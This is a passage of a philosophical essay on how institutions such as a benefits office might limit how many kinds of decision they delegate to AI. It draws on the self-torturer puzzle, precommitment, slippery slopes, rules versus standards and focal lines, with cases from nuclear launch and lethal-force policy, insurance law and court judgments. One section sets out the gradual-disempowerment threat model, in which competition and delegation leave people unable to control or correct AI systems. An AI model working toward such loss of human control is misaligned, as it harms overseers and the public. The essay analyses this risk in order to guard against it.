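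The size of the loss matters too, even when the signs are immediate. In Budolfson's game with a secret number from 1 to 1,000, playing a day too long costs only $100, so the player should keep playing until he loses. But if the loss were $5 million, he should stop about halfway, while still winning. On day 500, if he hasn't yet lost, 501 equally likely numbers remain. He would win $10,000 on 500 of them and lose $5 million on the other, so his expected gain from playing that day is zero, and on later days it is negative.

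The advice can also fail because the transfers damage the judgement it relies on. The self-torturer can presumably still recognise agony at setting 700, but officials who have made 70 transfers might never be able to tell that they had passed the best point. If the director expects this, she should set the limit while the office still has staff who can judge the AI's work, and set it below the point where she expects them to lose that ability.

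## Whether a reason to stop binds institutions as it binds a person

Philosophers had one person in mind when they devised their arguments for stopping. These arguments could fail for an institution such as the benefits office, whose officials change and disagree, or for a company whose rivals gain when it stops.

### A group whose members agree

In her 2006 article *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Andreou argues that environmental damage can go just as far without a conflict of interest as with one. Most people explain the damage by such a conflict, in which each polluter keeps the benefit and shares the harm with everybody else. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, is a community that values its health and also values luxuries whose production or use spreads carcinogens. One more month of luxury brings great rewards and no significant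 change in anyone's health, but many years of it do serious harm. Even a well-informed "unified collective" with these preferences can ruin itself.

If she is right, agreement among ministers, staff and claimants would not solve the office's problem. They might agree on who gains from the 41st transfer and who is harmed by its mistakes, approve it unanimously, and then do the same with the 42nd.

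Quinn's puzzle applies to a group only if the group has some lasting purpose. The Encyclopedia entry, which Andreou also wrote, sets aside people who have changed so much over time that they have no continuing concerns. An office can have such a concern if the law requires it to pay claimants correctly, because each director takes on that duty with the job. A collection of separate organisations may have none. The University of Reading article recounts an argument by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun and denies that global warming is his fault, since one drive does no meaningful harm. No single agent chooses the whole series of drives. An insurer that automates its claims department could make the same argument about the decline of human expertise across its industry. Quinn's puzzle doesn't show what the insurer owes to others, so its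 critics would need a separate argument for that.

### Officials who each see one step

Even in an office with a lasting purpose, there may be nobody who sees the whole series of steps. Its officials may then be as blameless at each step as the amnesiac self-torturer. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that "amnesiac" is slightly inaccurate, because he must also not know about the offers still to come. If he had forgotten the past but expected hundreds more offers, he would have a reason to think about where to stop.

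Suppose a different official approves each of the office's transfers and moves to another job soon afterwards. The sixtieth official finds that the staff struggle with unusual claims, and she blames poor recruitment, much as the amnesiac blames an accident for his pain. She doesn't know what the supplier will offer next, and the transfer she approves does no noticeable harm. If the office ends up making 100 transfers, an inquiry could interview every official without finding one who made a bad decision.

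Separate agencies can do the same thing at once. Suppose ten agencies each stop training caseworkers for a few kinds of decision because each expects to hire trained people from the other nine. Each agency has complete records of its own choices, but none can see that the supply of trained people is about to run out.

Unlike the amnesiac, who can't help his ignorance, an institution can give every new official a running total. Ministers who split up the decisions and never asked for a total could still be at fault under White's rule, because they should have known.

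The amnesiac also shows why a number can be more useful than a standard. Suppose he finds a note on the dial in his own handwriting. "Don't go too far" won't help him, because one step never seems far, but he can obey "Never go above 300" without knowing that he is in a series. He may still think the current offer is a one-off and decide that the note doesn't apply, so he should have written down his reason too. An office that records only the number 40 leaves its later officials with the same doubt about whether the limit applies.

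An official who knows about the series may still not know what to do if she controls only one step. Tenenbaum and Raffman's permission to refuse depends on having several chances to refuse. An official who approves one transfer in her career has one chance, and her refusal achieves little if her successor accepts. If only her own chances count, she is like Barry, who gets a single offer, and she should accept. She may refuse on the office's behalf if the office's chances count. This second view fits public office better, since she is using the office's authority and not her own. But it gives her a good reason to refuse only if her successors are likely to carry on what she is doing, and a rule is one way to make that likely.

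### Binding one's successors

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known argument that a society can bind itself as a person can. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he compared constitutions to the ropes that hold Odysseus to the mast. Citizens who foresee in a calm period that they will later want to do something rash can make it harder by requiring a large majority or a long delay. Spinoza had already made the comparison for kings, who usually instruct their judges to disregard even the king's own orders if they contradict established law. Elster also saw the difficulty that each generation wants to bind the next without being bound by the last.

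By 2000, when he published *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster had become much more doubtful about self-binding in politics. He quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this a little too strong but closer to the truth than the view that politics is mainly self-binding. People who write a constitution may be restraining their opponents rather than themselves. Elster also doubted whether constitutions can bind a society at all. Odysseus had a crew to hold him, but nobody outside a society can enforce its constitution if enough of its members want to break it.

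Both doubts apply to the office. If the director gets the ministry to fix the limit at 40 for ten years and leaves after two, her successors will have to resist most of the temptation. Some caseworkers may support the limit to protect their jobs. The ministry can also remove the limit.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the comparison on democratic grounds. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he describes a man who gives a friend his car keys before a party and asks her not to return them if he is drunk. He contrasts this with a woman who has settled on a religious faith after long uncertainty, locks up her theological books, and gives a friend the key, telling him never to return it. If her doubts return and she asks for the key, a friend who refuses is siding with one of her considered views against another, rather than protecting her from impaired judgement. Waldron thinks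 constitutional limits are usually like the second case, because citizens disagree in good faith about what rights people have, and a later majority that changes its mind need not be weak-willed or have impaired judgement. An earlier majority's vote for a limit does not make the limit democratic, just as a dictatorship would be undemocratic even if people had voted for it.

An arbitrary limit looks especially vulnerable to this objection. People who ban torture can tell later majorities that torture is wrong, but the director can't tell her successor that 41 transfers are worse than 40. She can reply, though, that making transfers can bind successors more tightly than limiting them does. If she makes 80 transfers and the experienced staff leave, a later director who wants people to decide claims won't be able to find experienced staff, however many voters support her. That later director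 could repeal a limit of 40 through the ordinary procedure. So anyone who shares Waldron's concern for later majorities has a reason to favour a limit that keeps those majorities' options open, provided they can change it. Waldron objects to limits that an elected legislature cannot override, and a legislature can override an ordinary statute.

### Majorities that shift

A limit that a majority can repeal depends on continued majority support. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses "slippery slope" for any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. In Bratman's slide, by contrast, a person predicts her own later choices. Because other people make the later decision in Volokh's cases, he thinks we have to ask whether later voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw a sensible line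 between it and the first decision, not just whether someone could.

One of his mechanisms is a fall in costs. A government that registers guns learns whose homes to search, so confiscation becomes cheaper and some voters may find it more attractive. Something similar could happen at the benefits office. Suppose a board of nine decides whether AI should handle rent claims, and then whether it should also handle medical claims. Either change requires an expensive new records system, which the board has to buy only once.

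| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 enthusiasts | Rent and medical | Rent only | Neither |
| 2 moderates | Rent only | Neither | Rent and medical |
| 2 economisers | Neither | Rent and medical | Rent only |
| 2 opponents | Neither | Rent only | Rent and medical |

The economisers think the system isn't worth buying, but if the office owns it, they want to use it as much as possible. In the first vote, enthusiasts and moderates approve AI for rent claims by five to four. In the second, enthusiasts and economisers vote to add medical claims, again by five to four. Yet six of the nine members would rather have neither change than both. The majority's preferences form a loop like the self-torturer's, although no individual member's preferences do.

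Tenenbaum and Raffman reply to Bratman that a rational person can still stop one step later, but this doesn't protect the board. Even though each member has consistent preferences and votes according to them, the board still ends up with an outcome most of them don't want.

The moderates could foresee this and vote against the first change, but the board would then lose something that five members wanted. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, and suggests that firm limits can reduce it. For example, people may accept small burdens on a right more readily if a constitution rules out large ones. The board could require six votes to give medical claims to AI. Only five members would vote to do so, so the moderates could safely vote for the change to rent claims. A limit on delegation can make people more willing to delegate up to the limit.

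Equality rules can also push an institution past its stopping point, especially if that point is arbitrary. Volokh points out that a court might find it discriminatory to adopt one measure without a second, similar one. Suppose claimants get an answer within a day for the fortieth kind of decision, which the AI makes, but wait six weeks for the forty-first, which a caseworker makes. A court that required a good reason for treating the two groups differently wouldn't find one, but a court that required only a rational basis for drawing a line somewhere could let the line stand. Volokh thinks such deferential tests can prevent the slide from one measure to the next.

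A decision can also change who has political power. If the nuisance of registration deters people from buying guns, there will be fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. In the office, caseworkers are probably the best-informed opponents of further transfers. As transfers reduce their numbers, their union loses influence and the supplier gains revenue it can spend on lobbying.

Volokh doesn't think every first step leads to a second. Of the six routes he lists from registration to confiscation, he finds only two fairly plausible. He also thinks slides would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time, and each liked policies less the further they were from a single favourite. The economisers don't meet the last condition. A director who defends a limit by predicting a slide should therefore be able to say who would cause it and why.

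### Rivals who don't stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a problem that remains even if the office can control its own future decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do the work, an organisation that keeps people in these roles has higher costs and acts more slowly, so it loses out to rivals that replace people with AI. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Organisations that grow richer this way can also use their wealth to influence law and culture, which makes the change harder to resist elsewhere. A company that kept to a limit on delegation under these conditions might shrink while its rivals took over its customers.

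Critics doubt that people would lose control in this way if each AI system did what its operator wanted. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this objection on LessWrong, but only for the case where making the systems obedient takes few resources. Paul Christiano had earlier proposed the "strategy-stealing assumption", that people with obedient AI could copy whatever an AI with its own aims could do to gain influence, and so keep their share of it. He also listed ways the assumption could fail. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because the organisations using those systems may stop serving people.

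Much depends on whether people can keep control of AI without spending more than rivals who give it up. The benefits office pays for control by employing caseworkers who can find the AI's mistakes. If other AI systems could find them as reliably, the office would need fewer caseworkers and have less need for a limit. Competitive pressure also varies between institutions. An insurer can lose customers to a cheaper insurer, but claimants can't switch to another benefits office, so a public agency faces that pressure mostly through its budget.

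Suppose two insurers, North and South, can each stop at 40 transfers or go on to 100. The first number in each cell is North's result and the second is South's.

| | South holds at 40 | South goes to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| North holds at 40 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North goes to 100 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

North and South each gain one unit by going to 100, whatever the other does. So both go to 100 and get 1, although each could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Andreou discusses such dilemmas between people together with similar ones within a single person, because in both, unrestrained choices can add up to a bad result for the choosers. But the self-torturer can save himself by resolving to stop, whereas North would get 0 if it resolved to stop and South didn't.

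A shared line is stable if neither insurer gains by breaking it. A regulator could achieve this with a fine of more than one unit. The insurers might also manage without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each values next year's result at 80% of this year's, and each will go to 100 as soon as it discovers that the other has. Holding the line forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.8), or 15. An insurer that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and 1 a year afterwards. If discovery takes *k* years, holding is better as long as 0.8*ᵏ* is more than 1/3. Cheating is worth about 13.9 if discovery takes four years and about 15.1 if it takes five, so the agreement survives only if discovery takes four years or less.

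In the usual theory, the insurers also mustn't know when their competition will end. If they knew year ten was the last, both would cheat in year ten, so neither would have a reason to hold back from cheating in year nine, and so on back to the first. This argument relies on the condition that a rational strategy must be the best response from every point that play could reach, which is called subgame perfection. Tenenbaum and Raffman credit the philosopher Donald Hubin with noticing that Non-Segmentation amounts to denying this condition for a game with one player. They think similar considerations would lead them to deny it for several players too, but they don't develop the idea.

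An exact number is useful to the insurers even if it is arbitrary. South's 41st transfer would do North no noticeable harm, so North might let it pass and make a 41st transfer of its own, and both might creep towards 100. If they have agreed on 40, both can see without measuring the harm that a 41st transfer breaks the agreement. North also has a reason to prefer 40 to 41 that it didn't have when they chose the number, because South may treat a 41st transfer as the end of the agreement.

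The table assumes that an insurer gains by going to 100 alone. In Quinn's puzzle, going all the way is bad for the man himself, whatever anybody else does. Suppose undetected mistakes are so costly that an insurer going to 100 alone gets 2 instead of 4. North then does best to hold at 40 if South holds, even without a fine. But North still needs to be confident that South will hold, because if South goes to 100, North gets 1 by following and 0 by holding alone.

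### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to arrange a shared commitment among governments. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", whose core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

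The first guardrail is a standard, despite the talk of a line in the sand. A government could hand over one more kind of decision, or fifty more, and still claim that people could step in. That claim would also be hard to disprove. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks may do more to stabilize an agreement, because they could help others discover a breach sooner. However, they apply to the companies that develop AI, not to the agencies and firms that delegate decisions to it.

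In early December 2026 the Compact was still a proposal, and the announcement named no other country that had accepted it. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation at home, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting for others makes sense if a country that restrains itself alone loses to its rivals, but Britain has a reason to set its own limits now if excessive delegation mainly harms the country that does it.

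### Which reasons an institution can give

Quinn's principle that a reasonable plan binds the person who made it is weaker for an institution, because later officials didn't make the plan. Bratman's point about coordination applies whether or not they made it, so it gives a new director a reason to keep the limit from her first day. It is also more reasonable to fear a gradual slide past the limit in an institution than in a person, since a board can slide without any member being irrational.

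The director can still defend a refusal as part of a vague project, provided the project belongs to the office, somebody keeps count of the transfers, and her successors are likely to continue it. Competition can remove this defence. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a dying man who has written a few pages and has no hope of finishing can't justify spending his last hours typing by saying that he is writing a book. An insurer that will go out of business if it stops at 40 transfers is in a similar position, because refusing the 41st won't keep people in control of anything for long. To defend the refusal, it would need an agreement with its rivals or a law that covered them all.

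Precommitment changes the most when it moves from a person to an institution. When the director binds the office, she mainly binds other people, so her own future weakness isn't enough to justify the limit. She can tell her successors that the limit preserves a choice they would otherwise lose, as long as they have a fair way to change the limit.

The argument that some number of transfers must be best works only if there is an agreed measure of how well the office is doing. The office has to weigh savings for taxpayers against mistakes that hurt claimants, and a vote may not rank the options consistently, as the board of nine shows. If a law or a minister settles how much each counts, the office can estimate a best range and pick a number within it. If nobody has settled that, the members may still agree on a limit as a compromise. Each member then has a reason to keep the limit even if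 it isn't the best number, because reopening it could leave them with something worse.

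## Where to draw the line: decisions reserved for humans

The director can tell her successors why the office needs a limit, but not why it should be 40 transfers rather than 41. A supplier may conclude that her rule has no authority at the exact point where it stops him. Courts have long dealt with the same complaint from people on the wrong side of a deadline or a tax threshold.

### Sixty months and fifty-nine

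In the 1920s, Kentucky charged 20 cents per $100 of debt to record a mortgage, but exempted debts that fell due within five years. Lenders had little choice but to record, because an unrecorded mortgage gave them no protection against other creditors. The Louisville Gas and Electric Company had issued $18,805,000 of thirty-year bonds, so it owed about $37,600. It paid under protest, sued, and won 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman*, 1928). Justice Sutherland wrote for the majority that two loans might be alike except that one ran for 60 months and the other for 59, and he called it arbitrary to tax only the longer one.

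Justice Holmes wrote in a dissent that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, so somebody has to fix a point between them. On its own, the point seems arbitrary, because it might as well be a little to one side. But there must be a point, and logic can't fix it precisely, so he thought courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

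On Holmes's view, a legislature needs a good reason to have a line and must put it somewhere reasonable, but it needs no reason to prefer 60 months to 59. The director can meet both requirements, because she has a reason for a limit and, on the invented figures used earlier, even putting the line ten transfers away from the best place lost only 6.25% of the best result. In a separate dissent, Justice Brandeis listed equally fine distinctions that the Court had upheld, including a law that required a mine to provide a washroom if 20 employees asked for it but not if 19 did.

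Sutherland's objection to charging some borrowers and exempting others entirely was stronger than his comparison of 59 months with 60. He accepted that Kentucky could charge more for recording a longer loan, in proportion to its length. A sliding scale would have removed the jump at five years, and Holmes's defence of drawing a line is weaker wherever a gradual scheme would work as well. The benefits office could soften the change at its own limit by letting the AI take over the 41st kind of decision while caseworkers kept deciding one claim in five by hand. But officials would still have to choose the fraction, and a supplier could soon ask why it shouldn't be one in six.

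### Rules, standards and misfits

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an official decides afterwards what a standard required. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for officials judging what they did. Writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when it will govern many decisions.

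Suppose the office needs 400 hours to list its 100 kinds of decision and agree on which it may transfer. An official can then check any proposal against this rule in an hour. A standard such as "keep appropriate human control" takes only 20 hours to write, but 40 to apply to each proposal. For *n* proposals, the rule takes 400 + *n* hours in total and the standard takes 20 + 40*n*, so the rule saves time from the tenth proposal onwards. Over 100 proposals, the rule takes 500 hours and the standard 4,020. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. An official who needs a week to work out whether a transfer is appropriate may just guess.

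Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as separate from whether it is fixed in advance. A limit of 40 transfers is crude because it ignores the differences between them. The office could write a finer rule in advance that counted a transfer of appeals as five and a transfer of form-checking as one. That rule might track the loss of skill better, but it would take longer to write and give suppliers more to dispute.

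Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that any rule can fit its purpose badly in some cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds from driving and lets some irresponsible sixteen-year-olds drive. "No dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant but doesn't exclude bears. Someone who ignores a rule whenever it gives the wrong result is treating it as a rule of thumb. For Schauer, people have a rule only to the extent that they follow it even in some of the cases it fits badly. So when the supplier proves that the 41st transfer is harmless, he has found a case that the rule fits badly, and he could have found one for almost any limit.

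Schauer's main reason for following a rule in such cases is that rules allocate power. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour decides how fast a car was going, while one told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what is safe. In the office, a limit of 40 allocates power just as well as a limit of 41 would. Either limit lets whoever can change it decide whether one more transfer is safe, instead of leaving that decision to the officials who negotiate with suppliers and need the savings.

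Officials need not follow the rule in every case. Schauer thinks American judges give legal rules presumptive force, which means they apply a rule unless they see a very strong reason not to. They take a quick look for such a reason each time instead of reopening the whole question. Officials who worked like this could make an exception for an emergency such as a flood, but would still refuse the 41st transfer if its only benefit was the usual saving.

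### Just on the wrong side

Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of valid disability claims and the AI would wrongly refuse only 2%. The office lets the AI make at most 40 kinds of decision, and disability claims are 41st on its list, so caseworkers still decide them. One of them refuses a woman who should have been paid. She can point out that the AI would probably have got her claim right. The office admits that transferring disability claims to the AI would have done no noticeable harm, so she has lost her income because the cap was set at 40, a number that nobody can justify.

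Every line leaves somebody just beyond it, but moving this one would still leave fewer people with her complaint. If the office moved the line to 41 and stopped there, disabled claimants would gain and people with the 42nd kind of claim would be no worse off than before. The same would be true of each further move, until the office had moved so far that it could no longer correct the AI.

A better reply is that her argument would work equally well for the 42nd kind of claim and the 43rd. If it gave her a right to a transfer, it would give one to everybody, and the office would have to make all 100. She would then depend on a system that nobody could correct. The office owes her a good reason for having a line, a reasonable place for it, and an assurance that nobody chose the place to disadvantage people like her, but it doesn't owe her a line at 41. It should also try to reduce the harm the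 line does her, for example by spending some of the savings from the first 40 transfers on a second caseworker to check disability refusals.

Louisville Gas couldn't have made her complaint. Its bonds ran for thirty years, so it would have owed the tax under any sensible boundary between short and long loans.

She might have more success asking why disability claims were 41st on the list. A limit on the number of transfers doesn't determine their order, and the order affects whose cases go to the AI. Drawing the limit at random doesn't solve this. If the director draws a number from 40 to 70, the 41st kind of decision has 30 chances in 31 of going to the AI, and the 70th has only one. The office therefore needs a reason for the order, even if it can choose the number arbitrarily.

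### Conspicuous places

Some arbitrary lines are easier to defend than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observes that each side in a negotiation would often concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and suspects that the other would too. He argues that they tend to settle at a place that stands out, because each expects the other to hold there. Someone who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold, but if he retreats to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. The place where they settle may be neither fair nor best, but anyone who wants to move it has to say where else it should be.

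Schelling thinks people recognise differences of kind more easily than differences of quantity. The two sides in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other, largely without any formal agreement. "No gas" was a simple limit, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Ainslie's bright line against drinking any alcohol works similarly.

A line between two kinds of thing can still be arbitrary. Schelling (2005) recounts in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* that by the end of the 1950s, nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional ones. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had already called the distinction false and wanted to break it down. If only the size of the explosion mattered, he was right. His opponents feared that once armies used any nuclear weapon, they would find no natural place to stop.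 Opponents of the neutron bomb, which does less damage to buildings, later argued that it would blur the boundary and make escalation easier. Schelling thinks this argument was surely valid, whether or not it should have been decisive.

Keeping the line meant giving up a possible source of clean electricity. In the 1970s, American experts rejected a plan to generate it by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, because they wanted people to keep thinking of all such explosions as bad. The line also grew stronger the longer it held. By 1964, President Johnson could appeal to nineteen years in which no country had used a nuclear weapon against another. Schelling compares those years to an investment that a single use might destroy.

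He also warns that people who dislike such a line may try to cross it when little is at stake, so that it won't stop them later. A supplier could likewise offer the 41st transfer for free.

### Nuclear launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement is political and not a treaty, and "human control" is a standard because governments could disagree about how much control is enough.

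American law comes closer to a bright line. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It is easier to check whether a person has acted than whether people are in control. But the section only states a policy. A Senate bill, S.4113, would add a flat ban. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon.

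The military may use AI for much of the work around the decision. Encode, the advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy permits AI in early warning and strategic communications. The section also supports using AI to model how weapons function, which helps maintain the stockpile. Congress said it was concerned that AI might make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

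Even if only a human can order a launch, an AI used for early warning can strongly influence the decision. Suppose the AI reports an incoming attack and the president has ten minutes to respond, with no other evidence. A person still decides and acts, but the AI may in effect have settled the decision. The rule protects against a launch that no human ordered, but does much less to prevent one that a human orders by mistake.

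### Lethal force

For other weapons, the United States relies on a standard. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement beforehand, by deciding when and where to use a weapon that will then select its own targets, so nobody has to approve each strike. American diplomats said at UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

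The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases when attacks come too fast for people to respond to each one. Its stated purpose of reducing the risk of failures that lead to unintended attacks is a reason to involve people, but it doesn't determine how much they should do.

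Congress has mostly kept the standard and added oversight. According to Lawfare, the defence act for 2026 gives Congress more insight into the department's use of autonomous weapons, including the legal analysis. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's notable provisions. A bill before the U.S. Senate (2026) would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by statute and oblige personnel to monitor the weapons consistently. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a defence bill approved by a Senate committee in June largely follows that language while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress can ask for both human judgment and wider use because the standard doesn't limit how many of these weapons the military uses. Even S.4113, which would flatly prohibit an AI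 nuclear launch, would permit autonomous weapons to use lethal force with "appropriate human judgment and supervision".

The UN talks in Geneva have moved towards similar wording. In 2025, their draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments that disagree about how much control a weapon needs can all accept that phrase.

Schelling explains better than Kaplow why nuclear launch has a rule and lethal force has a standard. A clear boundary separates a nuclear launch from other military actions. Lethal force has no such boundary, since militaries have long used mines and missile defences that engage targets without a person choosing each one. Kaplow's argument about cost would suggest the opposite arrangement, because militaries make many decisions about lethal force and hope to make none about nuclear launch. But a single mistaken launch would do so much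 harm that a government has good reason to write a rule it may never apply.

### Refusals of treatment

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's history and circumstances. This is largely a bright line because a person either holds a licence or doesn't, but someone still has to judge whether they are competent in the clinical issues.

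The ban does not mention approvals, so insurers can use software to approve routine requests quickly. They may also use it to organise records and compare requests with clinical guidelines, provided it doesn't rely solely on data about groups of patients. It makes sense to ban only refusals because a wrong refusal may badly harm a patient, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's history and needs, but that is a weaker reason for this limit because it would apply to approvals too.

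Legislators also did not have to invent a boundary or persuade insurers that one was workable, because California had required a licensed professional to make such refusals long before insurers used modern AI.

The wording still leaves hard cases. Suppose the software approves one patient's scan immediately and sends another's to a doctor, who approves it three days later. The insurer can argue that the AI caused no delay because it only passed on a request it could not approve, while the second patient can argue that she waited because of the AI. If the software also recommends refusal, the rule's effect depends on how carefully the doctor reviews the recommendation.

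### Court judgments

Italy's law on AI (Law 132 of 2025), in force since October 2025, reserves judicial decisions for judges. Under Article 15, when courts use AI, a judge must always decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what order to make. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and carry out supporting administrative tasks. For example, courts could use AI to schedule hearings or remove names from judgments before publication.

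This is a bright line in form, because legislators named a class of decisions. It is less clear when AI helps with part of a judge's work. If an AI system reduces 8,000 pages of evidence to a ten-page summary, the judge still assesses the evidence, but the system has influenced what she sees. Someone has to decide whether such a summary simplifies her work or does part of it for her.

The EU's AI Act, which also applies in Italy, states in its preamble that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". It links this to the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. If the reason is that litigants are entitled to the judgement of an accountable person, it would still apply however good AI became. Progress in AI is more likely to weaken Becker's argument, which relies on AI's limited understanding of patients.

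### A line the customer refused

Governments drew the lines in these four cases, but in another case a company tried to draw one. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

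*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

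The government denied that a supplier should draw a line at all, so a better argument for the line's exact place would not have settled the dispute. In Schauer's terms, the two sides disagreed about the allocation of power. A supplier's limit is also weaker in practice than a law, because a customer who dislikes it can look for another supplier. S.4113 would limit both of the uses that concerned Anthropic, but the limits would come from Congress and would bind the Pentagon whichever company's AI it bought.

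### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI head, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

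*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei distinguishes how much is at stake in a decision from how much power goes with it. A self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions on every journey, but it doesn't decide the speed limit or whether cars may enter the city centre. People can let it drive and still decide those questions themselves.

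The distinction between doing tasks and governing is harder to apply to a long series of tasks. Deciding one claim for a rent increase is a task, and so is deciding whether one illness prevents work. But if an AI system decides every claim of every kind, and no official can tell whether it is following the law, it seems to be governing the benefits system, even though the office only gave it tasks. It isn't obvious which transfer of tasks began this. To turn the distinction into a rule, someone would have to name the acts that count as governing, such as setting eligibility rules or appointing the system's overseers, and reserve them for humans.

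### Kinds and numbers

Lines between kinds of decision are usually less arbitrary than numerical limits, because there is often a reason to draw them exactly where they are. Refusing treatment can hurt a patient in a way that approving it usually doesn't, whereas the 40th transfer differs from the 41st only in coming first. Lines between kinds are also easier to remember than numbers and harder to shift by a small amount.

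The choice of which kinds of decision to reserve for humans is still partly arbitrary. A state that reserves denials of medical treatment could have reserved denials of disability benefits for much the same reasons. A country that reserves court judgments might let AI decide, in effect, which suspects its prosecutors charge. Legislators often choose the kinds that people already worry about or that another law already defines. They can defend each choice without being able to explain why they left other kinds off the list.

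The larger weakness is that such a line doesn't limit delegation outside the reserved class. If the benefits office reserves only the decision to stop a payment, it can hand the other 99 kinds of decision to the AI without breaking the rule. How much this matters depends on what the reserved work involves. A caseworker who decides whether to stop payments may have to examine income, rent and illness, which would preserve many of the skills she needs to correct the AI elsewhere. Someone who only confirms a claimant's identity would keep very few of those skills. The number of reserved decisions can also fall without anyone changing the rule. If the AI paid nearly every claim and flagged only a handful, staff would get little practice at deciding when to stop a payment.

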